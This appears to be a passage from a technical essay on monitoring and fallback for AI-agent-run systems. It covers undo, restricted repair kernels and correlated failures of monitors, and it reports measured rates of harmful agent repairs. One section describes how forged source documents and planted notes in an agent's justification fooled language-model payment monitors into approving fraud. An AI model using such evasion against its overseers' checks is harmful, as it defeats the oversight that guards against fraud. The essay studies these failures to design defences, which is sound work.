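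*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints, and as recoverable if the baseline controller can also start from it and keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 100 kilometres per hour is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while the state is still recoverable, so designers commonly make it switch early, by a safety margin based on the fastest possible change in the state and the time between checks.

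Designers also need a rule for switching back to the advanced controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a dwell time, a minimum period under the baseline controller, so that the system is stable before the switch.

The guarantee depends on the verified parts working. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, the original design protects against faults in the advanced controller but not against an operating-system fault that crashes the decision module or the baseline controller. One service's fallback can also cause errors in another. If Payments falls back to accepting orders without confirming payment, Warehouse may send out goods that nobody has paid for. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses this with contracts that specify what each component guarantees and what it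 assumes about the others.

### The timing condition for an overloaded service

A switch to the fallback succeeds only if

detection time + decision time + switching time < time left

where the time left runs from the moment the warning sign appears to the moment when the fallback can no longer rescue the system.

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests per second and keeps waiting requests in memory. At 12,000 waiting requests, it runs out of memory and crashes. A monitor reads the queue length every 5 seconds and triggers a fallback after two readings in a row above 2,000, so detection takes up to 10 seconds. The fallback is a rate limit that admits only 900 requests per second. It takes 5 seconds to reach every entry point, after which the queue shrinks by 100 requests per second.

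These numbers are invented, but the time a language model needs for the decision comes from a measurement. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) found that three agents together took 13.1 seconds to diagnose a fault, plan a repair and review the plan.

If 1,200 requests arrive per second, the queue grows by 200 per second, which leaves (12,000 − 2,000) / 200 = 50 seconds. If 1,400 arrive per second, the queue grows by 400 per second, which leaves 25 seconds.

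| Who decides, and what the fallback is | Total time needed | 50 seconds left | 25 seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, rate limit | 10 + 0.1 + 5 = 15.1 s | in time | in time |
| Language-model agents, rate limit | 10 + 13.1 + 5 = 28.1 s | in time | too late |
| Language-model agents, another copy of the service | 10 + 13.1 + 30.3 = 53.4 s | too late | too late |

The last row assumes that starting another copy takes as long as recovery after a restart did in Bindschaedler's tests, 30.3 seconds.

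The same calculation gives the highest safe threshold. If the queue can grow by at most 400 requests per second, the agents need a threshold below 12,000 − 400 × 28.1 = 760 waiting requests, while the fixed rule's threshold can be almost 5,960. A queue of 760 is less than a second's work, so ordinary bursts of traffic would trigger the rate limit repeatedly. A slow monitor therefore has to intervene early, and many of its interventions will be unnecessary.

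The monitor must also not lift the limit too soon. In the slower overload, the queue reaches 7,620 requests before the agents' rate limit takes effect and then needs 76 seconds to empty. If 1,200 requests per second are still arriving when the limit ends, the overload starts again.

Some violations cause harm immediately. In the DynamoDB outage, the regional name stopped working as soon as the clean-up deleted plan 110, so a monitor would have had no time to prevent the failure after the commit. For constraints like this, the monitor has to intervene before the commit or rely on an undo.

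### Sagas: compensating for finished steps

A saga is a long operation divided into steps that commit one by one, each with a compensating step that reverses its effect. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the idea in 1987 for database operations that run too long to keep everything locked. If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and the compensating steps C₁ to Cₙ, and step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

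T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

In the exchange example, the monitor blocks T₃, the dispatch of the new item. C₂ then reinstates the old parcel, and C₁ refunds the extra charge. This restores the customer's original order, so the block no longer leaves the exchange half done.

This does not restore the earlier state, because other services can read and act on the intermediate results. The customer's statement will show a charge and a refund, and the old parcel may leave a day late. Two-phase commit avoids such intermediate results by having all the services agree before any of them makes its change permanent. But *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) objects that two-phase commit needs more coordination and can leave agents blocked while the outcome is uncertain.

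Their system adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents, which can forget early steps in a long conversation. An agent that has forgotten a hotel booking won't cancel it when the flight falls through. SagaLLM therefore keeps three kinds of record outside the conversation:

- The application state contains the data itself, such as the bookings.
- The operation state lists each action with its inputs, its result, the model's reasons and the compensating action.
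- The dependency state is a graph of which actions depend on which others, and under what conditions.

After a failure, SagaLLM follows its dependency graph to find the actions that need compensation, instead of reversing everything. At critical points, separate agents that receive only a small part of the context check the work, because Chang and Geng don't trust a model to find its own errors. SagaLLM's records are an improvement over relying on the conversation, but the compensating actions still have to exist and succeed. For example, a complete record of a hotel booking won't recover the money if the hotel doesn't allow cancellations.

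### Where undoing fails

Before a program can reverse a step, it has to determine whether the step took effect. That is hard when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. If the program wrongly treats a payment as failed, it may pay again, and if it wrongly treats one as successful, it may request a refund of money it never paid.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with lost confirmations by running each of 12 business tasks in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation of a completed change removed. In 2,880 pairs, two small Llama models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. Where the normal run had succeeded, only 46.7 per cent of the disturbed runs did. Agents that simply retried produced a duplicate effect in 53.3 per cent of trials. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did no better with simple retries and recovered in 21.1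 per cent of such cases.

In 35 per cent of the trials with an international wire transfer, simple retries sent the money twice. Adding an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore a repeated request, reduced this to zero. Every retry of an urgent message to an engineer's pager sent a second message, because the receiving service didn't support such keys.

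Only 3 of the 12 services supported the keys. When the researchers added support to all 12, the two commercial models in the study recovered in 97.2 per cent of cases with no duplicates. The improvement came from the receiving services, not from better reasoning by the agents.

Interruptions in the middle of a change were harder to recover from. On four such tasks, simple retries and idempotency keys never led to a recovery. Agents that checked the state before retrying recovered in 25.9 per cent of cases, all in one cloud task where a query showed that the new version was already in place. In another task, the interruption left behind a lock file that the agent could not remove.

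Sah and colleagues left sagas out of the comparison because the agents had no ready-made compensating actions. The benchmark therefore shows how often an agent would begin compensating from a wrong assumption about what had happened, but not whether the compensation itself would fail.

Even with accurate information, a monitor can't reverse every effect. The recipient of a wire transfer may have to agree to send the money back, and an apology doesn't retract a sent message. Restoring the agent's memory doesn't reverse these effects either. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent gave its company chat account the name of a colleague it was supposed to ask for information. Resetting the agent would not have changed the name back. They estimate that a reset would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed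 again after a reset.

### Letting agents propose repairs and a trusted kernel carry them out

Restarting a faulty service is a common repair, and microreboot restarts only the smallest part that needs it. But even a small restart can have wide effects in today's systems. In traces from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, Bindschaedler found that restarting one service affected a median of 8 services and a maximum of 177. An AI agent with unrestricted command-line access could easily turn a minor fault into an outage.

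His design gives agents no such access. They can only propose repairs built from seven actions, and a small trusted program, the kernel, carries them out. Each action's type specifies how the kernel recovers if something goes wrong.

| Type | Actions | How the kernel recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Restartable | Restart a service | Runs the action again |
| Reversible | Restore traffic, cut off an unstable dependency, limit the request rate, change the number of copies | Applies the opposite action |
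| Compensatable | Drain traffic from a service, return to an earlier configuration | Runs a compensating step supplied with the plan |
| Irreversible | None of the seven | Refuses unless a person authorises the action separately |

Payments and messages to users count as irreversible. A repair proceeds as follows:

1. A fixed algorithm reads recent traces and works out which services have to restart together, in what order, and which have so many callers that traffic must be drained first.
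2. One agent diagnoses the fault, and another writes a plan.
3. The kernel checks that the agent has permission for each action, that each target belongs to the group from step 1, and that the plan doesn't conflict with another repair.
4. If a check fails, the kernel returns the exact reason, and the planning agent may try again, up to three attempts in all.
5. A third agent reviews the accepted plan and can still reject it.
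6. The kernel locks the affected services, confirms that the plan's conditions still hold and carries it out. It records every action in a log, so that it can finish or reverse the repair after a crash.

Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it worsened response times or error rates by more than 10 per cent for over 30 seconds. The agents ran on GPT-4.

| What the agents could use | Harmful repairs in simulation | Harmful repairs in a live test system |
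|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted commands | 77 of 100 | 27 of 30 |
| The seven actions | 24 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| The seven actions and a reviewing agent | 4 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

Bindschaedler argues that safety comes from the limited actions and the kernel, so nobody has to trust the agents. The live results support this, although with only 30 incidents the true rate of harm could still be as high as 12 per cent. The simulation supports it less well, because the kernel and the seven actions still allowed 24 harmful repairs, and the reviewing agent, itself a language model, reduced these to 4. A valid action can still do harm, such as restarting a permitted service at a bad moment. The simulation's rates are probably too high because it assumed the worst about how disturbances spread, but they suggest that part of the safety depends on an agent's judgement.

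The kernel also depends on complete traces. When the system records only half of the requests, the algorithm finds 46 per cent of the connections between services and may leave services out of the group. The design does little or nothing to speed up recovery. For services that receive outside traffic, recovery took 73.4 seconds, compared with 75.1 for the platform's automatic restart. For other services it took about 23 seconds, compared with 10 for the restart, because the agents need time to work.

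### STRATUS: trying a repair and undoing it if it makes things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets its agents use a much wider range of commands and relies on undoing the bad ones. It measures the severity of a fault as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state. The repairing agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS compares the severity before and after. If the severity has increased, an undo agent undoes the commands in reverse order; otherwise the repair stands.

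In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a repair raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the change to return the severity to 15. They prove that the severity never exceeds its starting value in any state visible between repairs. The proof doesn't cover the states during a repair, but customers would still be affected by the severity of 30 until STRATUS finished undoing the change.

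The proof also assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS rejects or replaces commands it can't reverse. For example, it moves a file to a backup instead of deleting it. But its lock applies only to its own agents. If another service reads a faulty setting during the repair and messages customers as a result, the undo restores the setting but can't recall the message.

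With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 69.2 per cent of the 13 repair problems in the benchmark AIOpsLab, while the best other agent solved 46.2 per cent. STRATUS solved 15.4 per cent without retries and 23.1 per cent when it could retry but not undo failed repairs. The improvement from adding undo is good evidence that failed repairs make later ones harder. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. Eight of the ITBench problems had an artificial fault that disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected component. Chen and colleagues concede that restarting may not fix lasting faults, such as a wrong configuration.

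Nobody has compared the two systems directly, and their results measure different things. Bindschaedler counted harmful repairs, whereas Chen and colleagues counted solved problems and did not report how often their agents made matters worse in the process. The kernel prevents many harmful actions before they run, but it can't carry out a repair that needs an action outside the seven kinds it allows. STRATUS can try more unusual repairs, but it causes some temporary damage and is slower. Its successful design took an average of 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 for the next best agent. Bindschaedler suggests combining the approaches. A kernel could then refuse irreversible actions and let the agents try those that STRATUS can undo.

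## When the monitor fails on the same cases as the system it watches

In Bindschaedler's repair system, one language-model agent plans a repair and another reviews the plan. Both ran on GPT-4, so if the planner misreads a trace, the reviewer may well misread it in the same way and let a harmful plan through. This is called a correlated failure, meaning that the two agents fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Two monitors that check the same action can also fail together.

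### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose two monitors check every action, either can block it, and each misses 5 per cent of violations. Both will miss the same violation 0.25 per cent of the time (5 per cent of 5 per cent) only if their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely.

Let a and b be the two miss rates and r the correlation between the misses, which is 0 for independent monitors and 1 for monitors that miss exactly the same violations. Then

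joint miss rate = ab + r · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance of the two results is the joint miss rate minus ab. The correlation r is this covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which are √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)).

| Correlation r | Joint miss rate if each misses 5% | Joint miss rate if each misses 0.1% |
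|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |

At a correlation of r = 0.5, the second monitor only halves the misses. Assuming independence underestimates joint misses by a larger factor as monitors get more accurate. For the more accurate pair, a correlation of just 0.1 makes joint misses a hundred times as common as they would be if the monitors missed cases independently.

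If two monitors miss violations at different rates, even a moderate correlation between their misses can be the worst possible. When one monitor misses 5 per cent of violations and the other 20 per cent, the correlation (r) cannot exceed about 0.46. At that value, the weaker monitor misses every violation the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

The same formula applies to a monitor and the agent it watches. Suppose each, judging the same requests on its own, would misjudge 5 per cent of them. At r = 0.5, both misjudge the same 2.6 per cent of requests, so the monitor misses more than half of the agent's mistakes. Engineers won't discover this if they test the monitor only on violations they planted. Auto mode may have had this problem, since most of the misses Anthropic examined came from the classifier misreading the user's consent, which the agent had presumably misread too.

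### How shared difficulty produces joint failures

Research on N-version programming established that two systems can have correlated failures even when the people who build them have no contact. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers first proposed the technique in 1978, but it stayed rare because every version costs about as much as the first. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment with them again.

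*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models redundant software with one function, θ(x). This is the share of all the programs teams might write that fail on input x, and it measures how difficult that input is. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty.

Now choose two programs at random, each without regard to the other. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

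P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

because the variance is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Independence would give only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur. In all other cases, programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than independence predicts.

The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose 90 per cent of violations are easy and a type of monitor misses 1 per cent of them, while the other 10 per cent are hard and it misses 41 per cent. Across all violations, the miss rate θ then has a mean of 5 per cent and a variance of 0.0144. Two such monitors would both miss 0.0025 + 0.0144 = 0.0169, or about 1.7 per cent, of violations, nearly seven times the 0.25 per cent expected if their misses were independent. The correlation in the first formula is r = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])), which here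 is 0.30.

Majority voting also does worse than a single program on the most difficult inputs. If 60 per cent of possible programs fail on some input, a majority of three fails on it 65 per cent of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same population. If designers require different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* shows that diverse methods lower the probability of simultaneous failure. The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, concludes that requiring different methods could in theory make simultaneous failure less likely than it would be if the versions failed independently. Designers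 would still have to find two methods that complement each other in this way.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on 27 programs that students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each had passed its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

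Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

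Some of the shared mistakes show what a difficult input looks like. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. All the common faults found in a first analysis occurred at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

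Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the technique, and three of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the task was small, the acceptance test too short and the development process casual, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

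Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no test of independence in the published UCLA results. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method closely related to UCLA's, did test independence and also rejected it.

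The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, since both experiments in its comparison that tested the assumption rejected it. It remained unclear whether a stricter process would at least reduce the number of joint failures, and the critics had no controlled comparison to show that it would. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not help much, though Knight and Leveson were parties to the dispute. Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the one program they had studied.

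### Copies of one model and mixtures of models

Language models also make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) cites two 2025 conference papers on this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al.) found that models make the same errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al.) found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A monitor with this preference will be most lenient with an agent built on a related model.

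In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) measured how much a second or third reading adds, which neither earlier finding settles. They used the card game Hanabi, in which players give each other hints about their cards. Each player followed one of two conventions for interpreting hints, and the models had to infer from a transcript of 250 games which convention each player used. The table covers players who had received a hint, so the transcript contained some evidence about them.

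| Three readers | Average error of one reader | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Worth how many independent readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |
| Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 1.63 |

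The last column gives the number of independent readers, each as accurate as one copy of the model, that would all be wrong as often as the three copies are. Three copies of Opus are equivalent to barely more than one independent reader. From GPT-5.4-mini to Opus, a single reader's error rate falls by almost two thirds, but the rate at which all three are wrong falls by less than half. When one copy of Opus misread a player, the other three samples made the same mistake 78 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. A better model makes fewer occasional errors but still makes those that every copy shares. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus used 13 times as many tokens, and three copies were still equivalent to only 1.10 independent readers.

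The mixed Claude team fails together less often than three copies of Opus, even though its members are less accurate on average. The gain is modest, as the Eckhardt–Lee result explains, because mixing removes the errors peculiar to one model, but a player who is hard to read remains hard for all of them. Across the five models tested, four Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini, a statistical model using only each player's difficulty and each model's accuracy already predicts joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. The exact figures won't carry over to monitors, because inferring a convention in a card game is a different task from judging violations.

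### Twelve monitors and three documents

Zanolini studies monitors directly, and adds an attacker who tries to deceive them. An AI agent proposes to pay a vendor, and the monitors compare the payment with the company's evidence. Three sources each contain the correct account and amount: the invoice e-mail, the vendor's record in the accounting system, and the vendor's web portal. Each monitor is one of four small open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma or Ministral) reading one of the three sources, which makes twelve monitors. All twelve also read the agent's justification, a free-text note attached to the payment.

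The attacker can falsify a source, or plant text in a source or in the justification, to get a fraudulent payment approved (a miss) or a correct one blocked. An attack's fooled set is the set of monitors that gave the wrong verdict on at least half of that attack's payments.

Before querying any model, Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and the criteria they had to meet. The pilot failed its main criterion. It put all the sets of fooled monitors on one list, and two of those sets covered all twelve monitors. In the classical theory of distributed systems, this means that no approval rule can be both safe and usable. But both sets came from attempts to block correct payments. Whenever monitors approved a fraud, they had all read the same falsified source. Zanolini based new predictions on this observation and fixed them before testing them on 6,560 new items.

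| Prediction for the second round | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Monitors fooled into approving a fraud all read the same source | Supported |
| No fraud attack and blocking attack together cover all twelve monitors | Failed |
| At equal safety, counting sources blocks at least 5 percentage points fewer correct payments than the best way of counting votes | Supported: 0.9% against 7.4% |
| A shared model family or source predicts joint failures better than a shared family alone or errors on payments without attacks | Supported, but a shared source alone predicted them even better |

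Under the rule that counts sources, a payment needs approval from readers of at least two sources. Zanolini gives the reason: "Three judges that read one document are one monitor counted three times." If the attacker forges the invoice, all four models that read it compare the payment with the false account number, find a match and approve. A vote among invoice readers would wrongly approve the payment, however many models took part.

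The second prediction failed because of a single note optimised to make Gemma block correct payments. The note fooled ten monitors, and only two, both invoice readers, still approved the payment. A forged invoice can make the same two approve a fraud. No rule based only on the approvals can tell these two cases apart, so it must either block the correct payment or let the fraud through. The plan had specified that this outcome would count as a negative result for the twelve monitors, and Zanolini reports it as one. A separate test, also fixed in advance, added a thirteenth monitor, a simple program that compares the payment with the accounting record, and this solved the problem. The program ignores notes, so under the Gemma attack the approvals came from two sources, the invoice and the accounting record.

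Some of the evidence for the first prediction follows from the design, because a falsified source can affect only the monitors that read it. The more informative finding is that text in the justification, which all twelve monitors read, hardly ever persuaded them to approve a fraud. In the second round's optimisation runs, the most successful note of this kind persuaded them in 8.3 per cent of attempts. Zanolini concedes that this resistance may come from the monitors' instructions, which were chosen before the attacks on the basis of unattacked payments.

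The later tests on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini models had no criteria fixed in advance. Planted notes almost never worked on these models, but forged records worked as well as they did on small models. Opus, Astra and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all 1,020 comparisons and were wrong exactly when their own source was false. Three models from different companies reading the same forged invoice therefore offered no more protection than a single model.

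The open model DeepSeek-V3.2 blocked 45 per cent of correct payments when the justification contained a hostile note, so a larger model doesn't automatically resist such notes. Opus blocked 30 per cent of correct payments when the invoice contained an odd line that looked like tampering. Because that line affects only the monitors that read the invoice, a rule that needs two of three sources to agree can still approve the payment.

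### Comparing the remedies

The measured effects of the proposed remedies differ widely. The figures come from different tasks, so only those for the payment task are directly comparable.

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Hanabi, three readers | All three wrong in 7.5% of cases, against 9.0% for copies of the best model |
| Different models | Payments, approval needs two model families | 31.1% of frauds approved |
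| Different evidence | Payments, approval needs two sources | 0.1% of frauds approved, 0.9% of correct payments blocked |
| Different evidence and a fixed rule | The same, with the simple program added | 0.6% of correct payments blocked |

Using different models helps against mistakes that only one model makes, and against planted instructions if at least one model resists them. In the payment study, all 38 blocking notes aimed at one or two model families fooled Ministral and none fooled Gemma, although a note based on the details of the payment later fooled two of the three Gemma monitors. Using different models doesn't help when they all receive the same false information, which is why the rule requiring two families performed so badly.

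Giving the monitor different evidence from the system it watches has the largest measured effect on shared failures. In the DynamoDB outage, a monitor that relied on Enactor A's outdated check would also have approved the old plan, whatever model it ran on. A monitor that read the live record in Route 53 could have rejected it. But two sources are not independent if both copy their data from the same place, and even with independent sources, an attacker who can falsify both defeats the two-source rule.

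A fixed rule can't be persuaded, although a false record will still mislead it. Zanolini concedes that if all three sources were structured records, three fixed-rule programs could do the whole job without a language model. In practice the invoice is an e-mail, and a program that only compares fields can't find the amount in it. Nor can it judge a change to code or a clause in a contract. The program's influence also depends on how the verdicts are combined. In a majority vote of thirteen, the twelve language models can outvote the program, whereas the two-source rule gives the program's approval full weight.

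People make correlated errors as well. Beaumaster and Schrater examined existing data on people labelling images, judging emotions in video clips and forecasting events. Three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent when labelling images, and 2.7 times as often in the other two tasks. Forecasters who could see one another's forecasts were wrong together more often than those who couldn't, but those who had only received the same training were not. As in the payment results, sharing information did more to align errors than sharing a method, though team membership may not have been random.

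Zanolini recommends passing doubtful payments to a person but didn't test this. How much a person adds depends on how many cases they catch and whether those are cases the model missed. In Anthropic's test with paid reviewers, the classifier missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands and the people missed 86 per cent. Even if their misses were independent, adding such a reviewer would only reduce the share of dangerous commands missed from 11 to about 9.5 per cent. A reviewer who sees few cases and has time to check an independent record might do far better.

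### When a correlated monitor still lowers the risk

Knight and Leveson's data suggest that a second check doesn't have to be independent to be useful. A single program failed on 0.07 per cent of cases on average, while three programs voting by majority failed on 0.004 per cent. Voting made failures about 18 times rarer, although if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001 per cent. In the NASA study, the rate fell from 0.6 to 0.02 per cent. In an earlier UCLA experiment with much less reliable programs, it fell only from 27 to 20 per cent, though the test cases may have been unusually difficult. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence of some gain but no agreement on its size.

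The case for a second check is strongest when disagreement leads to a safe state. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and switched the lights to red whenever their results differed. A program error could then endanger a train only if both programs failed on the same case. Similarly, when either of two monitors can block an action, the pair can't have a higher miss rate than the better monitor alone.

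This protection also causes more false blocks, because one mistaken monitor is enough to stop a permitted action. If each of two monitors wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of permitted actions, together they block almost 0.2 per cent when their mistakes are independent, but only 0.1 per cent when they make the same mistakes. Correlation between the monitors therefore reduces false blocks, although it also makes the pair worse at catching violations.

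An attacker can remove much of the benefit by choosing the cases. In the earlier example with easy and hard violations, two monitors missed 1.7 per cent of a normal mix. If an attacker attempts only the hard ones, the monitors miss 17 per cent, and if both read the same forged document, they may miss everything. Measurements on ordinary traffic don't reveal this. Very low failure rates are a problem even without an attacker, since Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates.

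The benefit also disappears if engineers accept a less reliable first monitor because they have added a second. Avizienis suggested that combining versions that had not been fully tested might both reduce costs and increase reliability. Suppose a team replaces one monitor that misses 5 per cent of violations with two cheaper ones that each miss 10 per cent, expecting the pair to miss 1 per cent. If the correlation r between their misses is 0.5, the pair misses 5.5 per cent, slightly more than the single monitor did.

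## How a monitor becomes a point of failure

A second monitor can reduce misses, but it is another program that can fail, and some failures leave the system worse off than it would be without the monitor. The monitor may break and stop the service it protects. It may act on wrong readings and shut down working parts of the system. Or it may keep running while its evidence never reaches the decision to block.

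### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and filtering out attacks. The company estimates that roughly 20 per cent of websites use it (Krebs on Security, 2025).

Cloudflare's Bot Management product is a learned monitor. Its model gives every request a bot score, which estimates whether a program or a person sent it, and customers write rules that block requests based on this score. The model's inputs are individual traits of a request, called features. A configuration file lists these features, and Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines so that the model keeps up with new kinds of bots.

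In its own report on the outage of 18 November, Cloudflare (2025) describes the following sequence (all times are UTC):

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions in the database that supplies the feature list. The change was part of an effort to make database queries more secure and reliable.
2. The query that builds the file asks for every column of a table with a certain name, but doesn't specify which database the table is in. Under the old permissions it returned one set of columns. Now it also returned those of an underlying copy, so the file contained duplicate features.
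3. The software on each machine reserves memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200.
4. On Cloudflare's new proxy, the program that every request passes through, the code noticed that the file exceeded the limit but had no instructions for handling the error. It crashed, and visitors received error pages.

The report also describes the file as having doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and it doesn't explain the difference.

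Customers still on the old proxy saw no errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, and rules for blocking bots wrongly blocked large numbers of requests. These rules evidently treated a score the model had never computed as a sign of a bot. Customers whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

Misleading symptoms delayed the repair. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so the query produced a bad file on some of its machines and a good one on others. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers didn't stop the distribution of new files until 14:24. They then installed an older file by hand, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The last services recovered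 at 17:06.

The fault also spread to products that were unrelated to bot scores but used the same proxy, including Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human. Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile at login, so many customers couldn't log in to route their traffic around the fault. Debugging tools slowed the network further by using a lot of processing power to collect details of the errors.

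The outage came from a carelessly written query, a fixed limit and missing error handling, all in the ordinary software around a learned monitor. The model's judgement played no part, and the model contributed only indirectly, because it needed a new file every few minutes and each one was another chance for something to go wrong.

### The same failure in a rule-based checker

Google Cloud had a very similar outage on 12 June 2025, although its monitor, Service Control, followed fixed rules. Service Control checks whether each request to Google's programming interfaces is authorised and within the customer's usage limit. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

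On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region to catch faults early, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and none existed during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. In a preliminary report, Google (2025) attributed this to an invalid automated update. The database copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it tried to read a missing value, then restarted and crashed again.

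Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the new check everywhere using its off switch, which Google calls a red button. Most regions then recovered. In the large region us-central1, however, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database by querying it all at once, because they didn't wait for random, increasing intervals before retrying. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's status page depended on the same infrastructure, so the first public notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud.

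In both outages, data with unexpected content reached machines worldwide within minutes, and the monitor's code couldn't handle it. Fixed rules make a monitor's verdicts easier to predict, but the monitor can still crash.

Switching off part of a monitor can also cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was updating its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. An internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the update, so engineers disabled the tool with a killswitch. As Cloudflare (2025) explains, the killswitch correctly skipped the test rules, but later code expected a result from them and failed. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare had used the killswitch several times before, but never on a rule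 whose action was to run another set of rules. Unlike in November, the defect was in the old proxy, and the new one kept working.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly favours killswitches, because engineers can respond better to unexpected behaviour when they have more ways to change a running system. Google's red button supports this view. But a killswitch is also code, so engineers need to test it on every type of rule they might have to disable.

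### How much downtime a monitor adds

A monitor fails closed if actions stop when it breaks. The service is then available only while both it and the monitor are working. If Aₛ is the share of time the service works, Aₘ the share of time the monitor works, and their outages are independent, the combined availability is

A = Aₛ × Aₘ

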